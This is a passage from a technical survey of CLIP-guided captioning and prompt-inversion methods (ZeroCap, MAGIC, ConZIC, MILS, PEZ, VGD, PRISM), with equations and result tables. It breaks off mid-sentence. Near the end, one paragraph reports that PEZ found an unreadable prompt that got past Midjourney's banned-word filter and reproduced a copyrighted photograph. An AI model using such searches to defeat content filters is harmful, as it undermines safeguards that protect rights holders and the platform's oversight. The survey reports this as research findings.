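Bayes' rule uses the probability of the image given the text, since the base model already supplies the probability of the text. The choice of normalisation can matter because a real CLIP model may give some texts high scores for almost any picture. Normalising over images corrects for this, to an extent that depends on which other images the user includes, but normalising over candidate texts does not. With an ideal CLIP model, either choice would work. The loss is lowest when $e^{s}$ is proportional to $p(I \mid T)/p(I)$,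 so for a fixed image, multiplying the base model's probabilities by $e^{s}$ would give Bayes' rule, and dividing by a sum over candidate texts would only rescale the result.

The captioning methods below compare texts for one image. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) describe both forms in *Visually Guided Decoding*, a prompt-inversion method that uses the probability of the image given the text.

### ZeroCap: CLIP in place of PPLM's classifier

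Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroCap*, steered GPT-2 with CLIP by changing its cache, much as PPLM does. GPT-2 continues the prompt "Image of a", and each new token takes four steps:

1. The program appends each of the 512 most likely next tokens to the caption so far, and CLIP scores the results against the image.
2. A softmax over the 512 scores, with a temperature of 0.01, gives a target distribution.
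3. Five gradient steps change the cache to bring GPT-2's next-token distribution closer to the target. A second term, with a weight of 0.2, keeps it close to the original distribution.
4. The program chooses the next token using beam search.

The method also works with sums and differences of CLIP vectors. For example, Tewel and colleagues take the vector for a photo of Barack Obama, subtract the vector for the American flag, and add the vector for another country's flag. The resulting caption should describe that country's leader.

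ZeroCap was tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with about five human captions each. The common measure CIDEr counts the word sequences that a caption shares with the human ones, giving more weight to distinctive sequences. ZeroCap scored 14.6, compared with 108 to 141 for three systems trained on COCO captions. Some of this difference reflects style, because those systems had learned how COCO's annotators write. ZeroCap also used a much larger vocabulary, with 8,681 words compared with at most 2,464 for the other systems.

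### MAGIC: adding CLIP's rating to the choice of token

ZeroCap's gradients pass through GPT-2 but not through CLIP, which only supplies the target distribution. A program can therefore use CLIP's ratings to choose the token directly. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, did this with a method called MAGIC. From the $k$ most probable tokens, it picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

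$$(1-\alpha)\, p(v \mid x_{1:i-1}) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j<i} \cos(h_v, h_{x_j}) \;+\; \beta f(v)$$

The first term is the base model's probability. The second penalises repetition by comparing the model's internal vector for the candidate, $h_v$, with those of earlier tokens. The third is CLIP's rating, a softmax over the candidate texts:

$$f(v) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{CLIP}(I,\,[x_{1:i-1},\,v])}}{\sum_{z} e^{\mathrm{CLIP}(I,\,[x_{1:i-1},\,z])}}$$

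On COCO, MAGIC used $k = 45$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$. It adds the terms instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and the difference can be large. Suppose the photo shows a dog on a surfboard and the caption so far is "A dog on a". In this invented example, GPT-2 gives "couch" a probability of 0.40 and "surfboard" 0.001, while CLIP rates them 0.10 and 0.80. Multiplying would favour "couch" by 50 to 1. MAGIC's sum, leaving out the repetition penalty, favours "surfboard" by 1.60 to 0.56.

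Because the terms are added, an unlikely but accurate word can be chosen, but so can an ungrammatical one. The limit of 45 candidates is the main protection against ungrammatical choices. In Su and colleagues' tests, captions were worse with 40 or fewer candidates, which left out useful words, and with 50 or more. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 improved captions greatly, values up to 2 made little further difference, and values of 2.5 or more made them worse.

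Su and colleagues compared the methods using the same GPT-2 on COCO and on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photos:

| Method | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, Flickr30k | Speed relative to ZeroCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decoding without the image | 7.7 | 8.9 | 50.4 |
| Closest caption from the training text | 13.6 | 10.0 | – |
| ZeroCap | 34.5 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| MAGIC | 49.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 |

MAGIC was nearly 27 times as fast as ZeroCap and more accurate. Adding CLIP roughly doubled the time per caption compared with the same decoding without an image.

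Although Su and colleagues call MAGIC training-free, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset's training captions, without the images. This took less than two hours and also helped ZeroCap, which scored 34.5 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 14.6 in Tewel and colleagues' own test. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Flickr30k captions instead and tested MAGIC on COCO, its score fell from 49.3 to 18.3, so a large part of MAGIC's result on COCO comes from learning the style of COCO's captions.

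Su and colleagues also used MAGIC to write five-sentence stories from a title. The program searched 3.3 million web images for one that matched the title and used it to guide the story, with a much lower $\beta$ of 0.15. Five graders rated stories for 200 titles on a scale from 1 to 5. Coherence with the title rose from 2.86 without the image to 3.20 with it, compared with 3.77 for stories written by people. *MAGIC-Enhanced Keyword Prompting for Zero-Shot Audio Captioning with CLIP Models* (2025) extends the approach to sound.

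### ConZIC: revising a whole caption

ZeroCap and MAGIC write from left to right, so they can't revise a word after choosing the ones that follow it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ConZIC*, instead revise a complete caption using BERT, the masked language model that Mix and Match also uses. The caption starts as a row of 12 masked positions. The program then visits each position in turn:

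1. It masks the current word, and BERT suggests 200 replacements.
2. CLIP scores the 200 resulting captions against the image, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The program keeps the word with the highest value of $0.02\, p_{\text{BERT}} + 2\, p_{\text{CLIP}}$.

ConZIC goes through the whole caption 15 times. The procedure resembles Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time given all the others, but ConZIC takes the highest-rated word instead of drawing one at random. ConZIC needs 36,000 CLIP ratings per caption, compared with about 450 for a ten-token caption with MAGIC. It is still about five times as fast as ZeroCap because it needs no gradients.

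With these weights, BERT's term can never exceed 0.02. BERT decides which words are available, but CLIP almost always decides which one wins. The effect is visible when Zeng and colleagues compare CIDEr with CLIPScore, a measure that multiplies the CLIP cosine by 2.5 and can therefore exceed 1:

| Method | CLIPScore | CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| ConZIC | 1.01 | 12.8 |
| ZeroCap | 0.87 | 14.6 |
| VinVL, trained on COCO captions | 0.78 | 140.9 |
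| MAGIC | 0.74 | 48.3 |

ConZIC has the highest CLIPScore and the lowest CIDEr. It searches for captions that CLIP rates highly, so a high CLIPScore mostly shows that the search works, not that its captions are better. Style explains part of the low CIDEr, but the captions are also less fluent. One caption, written with an added preference for positive sentiment, reads "A cute little white duck enjoys amazed chatting with an elephant."

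ConZIC did better on pictures unlike those in COCO. On simple sketches with reference captions such as "A drawing of a cat", it scored 34.4 on CIDEr, compared with at most 22.3 for the captioning systems trained on COCO and 21.1 for ZeroCap.

Other scorers are easy to add. For example, the program can include a classifier's probability as a third term. When Zeng and colleagues required a particular sequence of parts of speech, the share of words that matched it rose from 15.5% to 83.4%, while CIDEr fell from 12.8 to 10.9. Newer work still uses ZeroCap and ConZIC as points of comparison, and *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) describes them as the strongest training-free methods.

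### MILS: sending the ranking back to the language model

The methods above need the language model's probabilities. MILS, which Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues (2025) present in *LLMs can see and hear without any training*, needs only finished text. It relies on a language model that can follow instructions:

1. Llama 3.1 8B writes about 30,000 varied captions without any information about the picture.
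2. SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, scores each caption against the picture.
3. The program puts the 50 best captions into a prompt and asks Llama for better ones.
4. SigLIP scores the new captions, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

The first two steps are best-of-n with a very large n. The later rounds give Llama indirect information about the picture. For example, if the best captions all mention a beach, Llama can write more captions about beaches.

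According to DeepLearning.AI's research summary *Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, MILS scored 15.0 on COCO by METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms. An earlier method, MeaCap, scored 14.1. ZeroCap and ConZIC had each scored about 11.5 in their own papers, also without fine-tuning on captions. MAGIC scored higher, at 17.4, but its GPT-2 had been trained on COCO's captions. With other scorers in place of SigLIP, MILS also captioned video and audio. It scored 14.4 on video, compared with 11.3 for a trained video model, and 12.4 on audio, compared with 9.4 for an earlier method.

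Benhammou, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?*, reran MILS on 5,000 COCO images and compared it with two models that take images as input:

| Model | CIDEr | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILS | 32.3 | 116 h 40 min | $291.66 |
| GPT-4V | 59.2 | 6 h 48 min | $5.41 |
| BLIP-2 | 85.7 | 32 min | $0.65 |

MILS cost about 450 times as much as BLIP-2 and 54 times as much as GPT-4V, and its captions matched the human ones least. The rerun reproduced its METEOR score of 15.0, so an error in the rerun doesn't explain its low CIDEr score. As a research comparison, this isn't entirely fair to MILS, because the other two models learned to describe pictures from images and text together, while Llama, the language model MILS uses, did not. But for someone who just needs captions, a model that takes images as input is the better choice.

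### Checking for objects that are not there

Models that take images as input sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) uses CLIP-guided decoding to reduce it. The base model can already use the picture, so CLIP only has to help choose among descriptions that are mostly right.

CLIP is better suited to this task than to writing a whole caption, because its training rewards identifying the objects in a picture. But a CLIP-based filter could also remove correct details. Zeng and colleagues report that ConZIC and ZeroCap often leave out small objects. If mentioning a small object that is present barely raises the CLIP score, the score can't reliably distinguish that object from an invented one.

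### What CLIP scores miss

Like other scorers trained only on finished texts, CLIP can give misleading scores to unfinished ones. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra". Tewel and colleagues found that ZeroCap described zebras as striped animals because CLIP's score for "zeb" was too low for the program to choose it. Beam search helps by keeping several partial captions until the next token is added. MILS avoids the problem by scoring only finished captions, and ConZIC avoids it after the first pass, when every position has a word.

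CLIP also limits the length of the text it can score. Radford and colleagues capped the text at 76 tokens, and the released model accepts 77, including two markers for the start and end. If a program cuts off the rest, every continuation beyond the limit gets the same score. Reweighting then has no effect, and a search for a high-scoring prompt can add anything at the end without changing the score. *Long-CLIP* (2024) extends the limit to 248 tokens, enough for a detailed paragraph but not for a long story.

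CLIP is also weak at word order and relations. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this by pairing a correct caption with one with the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did only slightly better than guessing on relations like this one.

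The training task helps explain the result. A batch of 32,768 random pairs rarely contains two captions that differ only in word order, so CLIP can usually find the right caption from the words alone. Radford and colleagues' early experiments also support this explanation. Even with a text encoder that ignored word order, a model trained contrastively learned to recognise objects four times as efficiently as one trained to predict the caption's words.

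For captioning, the base model can correct some of these errors. GPT-2 would give a very low probability to grass eating a horse, however highly CLIP rated it. It can't help choose between "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", because both are plausible, so the caption may reverse the roles. The risk is greater when the scorer has a large weight, as in ConZIC, or when no language model scores the text, because a jumble of accurate words can then score as well as a sentence.

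Counting is difficult for a similar reason, since few captions in a batch differ only in a number. A program that relies on CLIP may therefore write "three dogs" for a picture of four, and a search for an image prompt may never settle on the right number. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, 2023) improved counting by training CLIP to reject captions with the wrong number.

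Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly improved results on word order by adding captions with swapped words to the training batches. But *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that such tests had greatly overstated these gains. Many of the wrong captions were so odd that a language model could reject them without the picture, and the gains were much smaller when both captions sounded natural. In a steering method, the base model already rejects odd captions, so the gains on natural captions are the relevant ones.

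Using a newer encoder doesn't by itself solve the problem. SigLIP learns to classify each image–text pair separately instead of ranking all the texts in a batch, but most of its mismatched training pairs still combine an image with a caption written for a different image. The encoder can usually reject such pairs without learning who is chasing whom.

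## Visually Guided Decoding: recovering a prompt from an image

Prompt inversion means finding text that makes an image generator produce a picture similar to a given one, whereas captioning means describing the picture for a person. An artist might use prompt inversion to borrow the look of a picture whose prompt is unknown, and a researcher might use it to learn which words a generator associates with an image. No single prompt is correct, because different prompts can produce similar pictures and the same prompt produces a new picture each time.

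In Visually Guided Decoding (VGD; Kim et al., 2025), a language model writes the prompt while CLIP compares it with the image. VGD responds to three earlier methods that search with gradients, Textual Inversion, PEZ and PH2P.

### Searching with gradients

Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available weights. A text encoder from CLIP turns the prompt into vectors. A second network then starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by those vectors. During training, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed picture $x$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy version $x_t$:

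$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(T)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $f(T)$ is the encoded prompt and $t$ sets the amount of noise. A prompt that fits the picture helps the network predict the noise, so after training the same loss can measure how well a prompt fits.

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) used this loss in Textual Inversion, a method that learns one new "word", written $S_*$, from three to five pictures of an object or a style. The word is a vector added to the generator's vocabulary table. The method puts $S_*$ into neutral phrases such as "A photo of $S_*$" and adjusts its vector over 5,000 gradient steps, while the generator's weights stay fixed. A user can then ask for an oil painting of $S_*$. The vector can hold details that are hard to describe, such as the colour pattern of a particular teapot. But it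 is a soft prompt, so nobody can read it, edit it or paste it into a different generator.

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced, finds a hard prompt, one made of real tokens. It doesn't run the image generator during the search. Its loss is one minus the CLIP score between the prompt and the target picture. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt and repeats three steps 3,000 times:

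1. It finds the real token nearest to each vector.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for the prompt made of those real tokens.
3. It uses this gradient to move the continuous vectors, not the real tokens.

The continuous copy lets small steps add up. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves the vector 0.1 towards 1. A method that snapped to the nearest token after every step would keep returning to 0. PEZ's vector moves on to 0.2 and 0.3, and the nearest token changes once the vector passes 0.5.

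Wen and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as a mix of real words and gibberish. One prompt for a night scene included "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of the picture, among other fragments. Some prompts contained emojis.

They measured success with CLIP-I, the CLIP similarity between the target picture and a picture generated from the recovered prompt. Longer prompts always fitted CLIP better, but they did not always produce closer pictures, and about 16 tokens worked best. Beyond that length, the search was over-optimising, improving its CLIP score without improving the image. Soft prompts were even more prone to this. When Wen and colleagues optimised eight free vectors against CLIP, they reached a CLIP-I of only 0.408 on web images, compared with 0.697 for eight real tokens, even though CLIP and the generator shared a text encoder.

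*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) introduces PH2P, which also keeps a continuous copy of the prompt but goes back to the generator's own loss. Mahajan and colleagues found that the prompt matters mainly when the picture is very noisy. For a picture of a snowy cabin, the unrelated prompt "Two dogs playing" gave almost the same loss as the true prompt at low noise levels, but the two losses diverged at higher levels. PH2P therefore uses only the noisier half of the timesteps. It also replaces PEZ's optimiser with L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose better steps. On COCO, PH2P reached a CLIP similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.72 when it used all timesteps and 0.65 with a standard optimiser.

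PEZ scored 0.72 in the same test. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on COCO, PEZ scored 0.687 and PH2P scored 0.589. The two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different samples of pictures, which may explain part of the reversal. PH2P's prompts contain fewer stray symbols than PEZ's but still aren't sentences. One for a skiing picture reads "alps tux beautiful skiing else S after resort".

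### Why the prompts read as gibberish

Kim and colleagues explain the gibberish with Bayes' rule. A method that looks for the text $T$ most likely to produce the picture $I$ maximises

$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(I)\, P(T \mid I)}{P(T)}$$

Because $P(I)$ is the same for every text, the search maximises $P(T \mid I)/P(T)$. Visually Guided Decoding argues that this must lower $P(T)$, the ordinary probability of the text, which makes the text awkward.

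The formula is right, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. In an invented example, "a wolf in the snow" might have a probability of $10^{-10}$ in general and $10^{-7}$ given a certain picture, while a jumble of the same words might have $10^{-18}$ and $10^{-15}$. Both texts are 1,000 times more probable given the picture, so both have the same $P(I \mid T)$. Dividing by $P(T)$ only cancels the advantage that good language has in $P(T \mid I)$, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes grammar.

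A search can return gibberish even if CLIP scores it no higher than good English. The five words can be put in 120 orders, only a few of which are good English, and CLIP scores those few little higher than the rest because it is only weakly sensitive to word order. A search over all strings of tokens includes even more gibberish.

Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, tested what happens as the language term loses influence. They applied classifier-free guidance to a captioning model, contrasting its predictions with and without the picture. This favours captions with a high value of $P(T)\,P(I \mid T)^{\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 1$ the model captions normally, and higher values give more weight to $P(I \mid T)$. To measure how well a caption identified its picture, they checked how often CLIP ranked that picture first among all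 the test pictures:

| γ | CIDEr, COCO | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.1 | 26.5% |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 78.6 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 41.7 | 49.4% |
| 4 | 17.3 | 44.7% |

With moderate guidance, captions used rarer words because those words were more specific. On photos of dogs, the share of captions that named a breed rose from 1.9% to 42.4% at $\gamma = 2$, while the share of named breeds that were correct fell slightly, from 61.7% to 58.5%. At $\gamma = 3$, the captions began to repeat words ("woody woody") and include invented ones ("misshappi").

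With a perfect model, stronger guidance should keep making the picture easier to identify, but at $\gamma = 4$ it became harder. Kornblith and colleagues suspect that the contrast between the two predictions is a noisy estimate. Some of the nonsense words may therefore come from errors in tiny probabilities, which can also give strange tokens high scores when two language models are contrasted.

A more direct test keeps the CLIP objective and adds or removes only the language term. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran this test in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), using AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time. With GPT-2 rating the language, AutoDAN produced the phrase "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head with smile" for a picture of a goblin. The phrase is readable, although no franchise called Magic Treefolk seems to exist. Without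 GPT-2, the prompt began "animated jester troll grass wordpress goblin".

Williams and colleagues also tried random search, which swaps tokens at random and keeps the swaps that help. Its prompts were gibberish too, even though it uses no gradients, so gradients aren't the cause of the gibberish. Adding GPT-2 also raised AutoDAN's CLIP similarity, which suggests that a good match doesn't require improbable text.

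The language term that Kim and colleagues propose therefore fixes the problem, but only if it has enough weight. When Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts for text classification, they added a fluency term with a weight of 0.003, and they report that none of the methods they tested on that task produced coherent English.

### How VGD writes a prompt

VGD looks for the text with the highest value of

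$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)\; P_{\text{LLM}}(T)^{\alpha}$$

The second factor comes from an ordinary language model, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. VGD approximates the first factor, the probability that the generator produces the target image, with CLIP's probability of the image given the text, because computing the first factor directly for every candidate word would take far too long. Kim and colleagues justify this by noting that Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a frozen CLIP text encoder.

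At $\alpha = 1$ the product is Bayes' rule again, and the best text is the most probable one given the picture. VGD therefore turns prompt inversion back into a kind of captioning, with a language model instead of human captions determining what counts as a good prompt. Kim and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.67$. Raising the whole product to the power 1.5 doesn't change which text scores highest, so this is the same as giving the language term an exponent of 1 and CLIP a control strength of about 1.5.

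The search runs like this:

1. The program instructs the language model to write a one-sentence prompt for Stable Diffusion that covers the objects, people, background and style. It also writes the opening of the model's answer ("Sure, here is a prompt…").
2. CLIP compares every token in its own vocabulary with the picture, and the best match becomes the first word of the prompt. A language model that can't see the picture needs this hint.
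3. The language model extends each partial prompt with its ten most probable next tokens. Once the search holds ten partial prompts, this gives 100 candidates.
4. The program computes the combined score of each candidate and keeps the best ten.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no extension improves the score or the prompt reaches a length limit. The highest-scoring prompt wins.

Suppose the picture shows a wolf and the prompt so far is "Photo of a". In this invented example, the CLIP column gives the log probability of the picture given the whole prompt. The language column counts only the new word, because all the candidates share the earlier ones:

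| Next word | CLIP | Language model | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.3 | Score, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | −1.0 | −4.0 | −1.00 | −2.20 | −3.68 |
| dog | −2.2 | −1.5 | −2.20 | −2.65 | −3.21 |
| wolfxq | −0.9 | −12.0 | −0.90 | −4.50 | −8.94 |

With the language term weighted at 0.67, "dog" beats "wolf" because the language model gives it a much higher probability. The two tie at 0.48, and "wolf" wins at 0.3. With no language term, a meaningless token with a slightly better CLIP score ranks first. In VGD, the limit of ten proposals also guards against this, because the language model would hardly ever propose such a token. The search also keeps ten partial prompts, so "wolf" would probably remain among them and could still win if later words fit it better.

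Every added token lowers the language term. A word with a probability of 0.2 lowers the log score by $0.67 \times 1.61 = 1.08$, so adding it improves the total only if it multiplies CLIP's probability of the picture by more than about 2.9. That probability can't exceed 1, so further tokens should stop helping once the prompt distinguishes the target from other pictures. However, several published prompts end mid-word, such as at "chihuahu" or "foresh", which suggests that they reached the length limit before the stopping rule took effect.

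VGD gives CLIP plain text, so unlike the scorers in GeDi and DExperts, CLIP doesn't need to share the language model's vocabulary. Scoring unfinished text also does less harm than in sentiment control, because the first half of an image prompt is usually a usable prompt already. VGD still has difficulty with words split into several tokens, as ZeroCap did with "zebra".

VGD's limit of ten proposals is much stricter than FUDGE's or MAGIC's, so VGD is more likely to miss the best word for the picture.

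### The results against the claims

Kim and colleagues tested VGD on 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION (pictures from the web), COCO, Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated pictures with their original prompts). They ran VGD with Llama 2, which never sees the picture, and with LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. The first four columns of results show CLIP-I. The last one is BERTScore on COCO, which compares a prompt with human captions by matching the vectors of their words:

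| Method | Tokens | LAION | COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 1 | 0.388 | 0.569 | 0.522 | 0.697 | – |
| PH2P | 16 | 0.442 | 0.589 | 0.413 | 0.678 | 0.820 |
| PEZ | 16 | 0.538 | 0.687 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 0.795 |
| PEZ | 32 | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| PEZ | 64 | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| VGD, Llama 2 | 32 | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.735 | 0.842 |
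| VGD, Llama 2 | 64 | 0.511 | 0.678 | 0.514 | 0.753 | 0.823 |
| LLaVA caption | 32 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| VGD, LLaVA | 32 | 0.573 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.769 | 0.854 |

The paper states that VGD's pictures are the most similar to the originals, and that the LLaVA version scores best on all four collections. The table supports this for three of them, but on Celeb-A, PEZ scores higher, with 0.622 against 0.546. This is possibly because PEZ can choose any token in CLIP's vocabulary, including pieces of names, while a language model is unlikely to have a particular celebrity's name among its ten best guesses.

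The text-only version performs worse. It scores below PEZ on all four collections at 32 tokens. It scores above PEZ on three of them at 64 tokens, but mostly because PEZ gets worse as prompts get longer. It beats PEZ's best score across all lengths only on Lexica.art.

VGD's prompts are far easier to read. For a picture of two lions in Kim and colleagues' paper, VGD wrote "Lioness and her cub sniff up close; a vibrent sun rose above them", while an earlier kind of hard prompt begins "lovely parents admiration lips touch takelesson rogworldcup". Text-only VGD's prompts also had lower perplexity than PEZ's on COCO at 32 tokens (89 against 767). The pictures generated from text-only VGD's prompts got closer to the target as the prompts grew from 16 to 64 tokens, while PEZ's mostly got further away. Because a language model limits the choice of words, VGD's search has fewer ways to raise the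 CLIP score without describing the picture.

CLIP's contribution is harder to isolate when the language model also takes the image as input. The LLaVA version of VGD scored higher on CLIP-I than LLaVA's own captions, by 0.08 on COCO and 0.19 on Lexica.art. But the captioning instruction was to describe the scene in one sentence, while VGD's was to write an image prompt that included the style. Style matters a great deal for the pictures on Lexica.art, so part of the improvement there may come from the instruction rather than from CLIP.

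Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the set-up looks the same. PEZ scored 0.697 on LAION in Wen and colleagues' test with eight tokens, but 0.538 in this one with 16. Its COCO scores were close in the two tests (0.674 and 0.687). The two groups drew their LAION pictures from different versions of the collection, which may explain the difference in the LAION scores.

The CLIP model that measures CLIP-I is also not fully independent of the one used for steering. Like Wen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used a larger model for evaluation than for steering, but Kim's two models were trained on the same collection of web images, so they may share some mistakes.

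In a separate test, people saw pictures from five methods and chose the one closest to the target. They chose VGD's picture 60.5% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The test used 65 pictures from Lexica.art, the only collection where text-only VGD beats PEZ's best score, so the preference might be weaker on photographs.

VGD was also the fastest method. On one graphics card, it took 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 103 seconds for Textual Inversion, 193 seconds for PEZ, and about nine and a half hours for PH2P.

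### What CLIP and the language model each contribute

Kim and colleagues removed each half of the score in turn, using Llama 2, 32 tokens and the Lexica.art pictures. Here BERTScore compares the recovered prompt with the original prompt:

| Version | CLIP-I | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Both | 0.735 | 0.801 |

Adding the language model improves the wording but lowers CLIP-I by 0.033. Searching with CLIP alone matches the LLaVA version's 0.769 and beats PEZ's 0.745 at the same length, so a search can get a high CLIP-I without gradients. Someone who needs only a similar picture, not a readable prompt, would do better using CLIP alone.

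The table also shows a weakness of BERTScore. A language model that did not use the picture scored 0.791, only 0.01 below the full method. On this collection, BERTScore evidently depends more on whether a text sounds like a prompt than on whether it describes the right picture. VGD's higher BERTScore is therefore good evidence that its prompts are better worded than PEZ's, but weak evidence that they describe the picture better.

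VGD's score depends heavily on the choice of CLIP model. It scored 0.735 with the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, and 0.655 and 0.626 with two of OpenAI's original CLIP models. Kim and colleagues conclude that CLIP can stand in for the generator only when the generator uses the same text encoder. This is plausible, but the matching model was also the largest of the three, and it was trained on the same data as the model that measured the results. Size alone can't explain the scores, since the larger OpenAI model did worse than the smaller one. Repeating the test with a generator built on one of OpenAI's encoders would show whether the matching CLIP model still scores highest.

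The choice of language model matters less. At 32 tokens on COCO, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B all scored between 0.656 and 0.670. Kim and colleagues call the differences marginal, but they were larger on Celeb-A, where scores ranged from 0.466 for Mistral to 0.540 for Llama 3. With Llama 3, text-only VGD also scored slightly higher than PEZ on Lexica.art at 32 tokens (0.752 vs. 0.745).

### Editing, style transfer and shorter prompts

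A readable prompt is easier to change. When Kim and colleagues replaced "winter" with "spring" in a recovered prompt, or changed the number of wolves, the new picture changed to match. When they asked for four wolves using PEZ or Textual Inversion, the number did not change. With PEZ, a user often can't tell which part of the prompt controls what. Users can also combine the contents of two pictures by joining their prompts. This works with PEZ too, but in an example with five pictures, PEZ's combined prompt lost several of them. These comparisons rest on selected examples, not on measured success rates.

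For style transfer, VGD takes about four pictures with a common style and searches for one prompt that fits them all. The language model is now instructed to give the painting style, colours and shapes. One result was "Art style: Dreamy Galactic", which a user can attach to "A tiger" or "The streets of Paris". PEZ's prompts for the same task include "resonvillains stargazing illustration tutorials". In the human comparison, people chose VGD for style transfer 52.6% of the time.

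Both methods can also shorten a long prompt, which is useful because CLIP limits prompt length. PEZ searches for a short prompt whose CLIP text vector is close to the long prompt's. In Wen and colleagues' examples, three or four tokens sometimes produced a similar picture. VGD gives the long prompt to the language model and asks for a shorter one that would generate the same images. Kim and colleagues report little loss of CLIP-I on Lexica.art.

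Unreadable prompts can help people get around a filter. The image service Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that matched the CLIP vector of "Afghan girl" without the banned word, and Midjourney reproduced the photograph. Banning more words didn't help, because PEZ could search for another prompt that avoided those words too.

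VGD does worst on crowded pictures. Its prompts tend to describe the main object and miss smaller ones in the background, which Kim and colleagues attribute mainly to CLIP's image encoder. The language model can't supply the missing details if it isn't given the picture. When it does propose one, the CLIP score may not rise enough to make up for the extra words.

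## Searching for prompts by proposing, scoring and revising

Visually Guided Decoding (VGD) builds a prompt token by token, without checking which picture the prompt produces. Other prompt inversion methods work with complete prompts. A model proposes several, a scorer rates them, and the best ones shape the next proposals. In most of the newer methods, the proposals come from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. Some run the image generator during the search so that the scorer can compare the generated pictures with the target.

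### CLIP Interrogator: a caption plus keywords

CLIP Interrogator, a widely used free tool, picks most of its words from a fixed list. It combines a caption from the captioning model BLIP with artists, mediums and styles that CLIP matches to the picture (pharmapsychotic, *clip-interrogator*). The lists in pharmapsychotic's code also include art movements and loose descriptive phrases called "flavors". Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Prompt*, put the whole keyword bank at more than 100,000 entries.

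The bank keeps the search short but limits what the prompt can describe. CLIP also sometimes picks absurd entries. In one example from *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024), the tool added "darth vader sitting at the table" to a prompt for a group of cubist paintings.

### Revising a prompt after seeing its picture

Ren and colleagues' own method, ARPO, starts with a caption from BLIP-2 and improves it in rounds:

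1. The image generator makes a picture from the current prompt.
2. A vision-language model describes how this picture differs from the target, and a language model turns the differences into short phrases that might reduce them.
3. The program pools the new phrases with those already in the prompt. It builds the next prompt from this pool by repeatedly adding the phrase that most raises the CLIP score with the target, until no phrase helps.

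Ten rounds are usually enough. The generated picture influences which phrases the models propose, but the scoring compares only the text with the target.

PRISM, a method by He and colleagues, scores the generated picture itself. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, writes a prompt, and a fast generator, SDXL-Turbo, makes a picture from it. A second copy of GPT-4V acts as a judge and rates the picture's similarity to the target from 0 to 10. The first copy then receives the picture and the rating, suggests an improvement and writes a new prompt. Six of these conversations run in parallel for five rounds, which gives 30 prompts. The judge then rates the best five again, and PRISM returns the one with the highest rating.

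PRISM therefore combines best-of-n with revision. He and colleagues tested how much each contributes, using 100 pictures made with Stable Diffusion:

| Version | Prompts | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt from GPT-4V | 1 | 0.756 |
| Best of 30 independent prompts | 30 | 0.769 |
| The same, with a second rating | 30 | 0.771 |
| Six conversations of five rounds | 30 | 0.771 |
| The same, with a second rating (PRISM) | 30 | 0.776 |

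About three-quarters of the improvement comes from writing 30 independent prompts and choosing the best one. Revision adds at most 0.005, which could be due to chance with 100 pictures.

He and colleagues also used the recovered prompts with four generators, and they report that PRISM's prompts transfer better than those of older methods:

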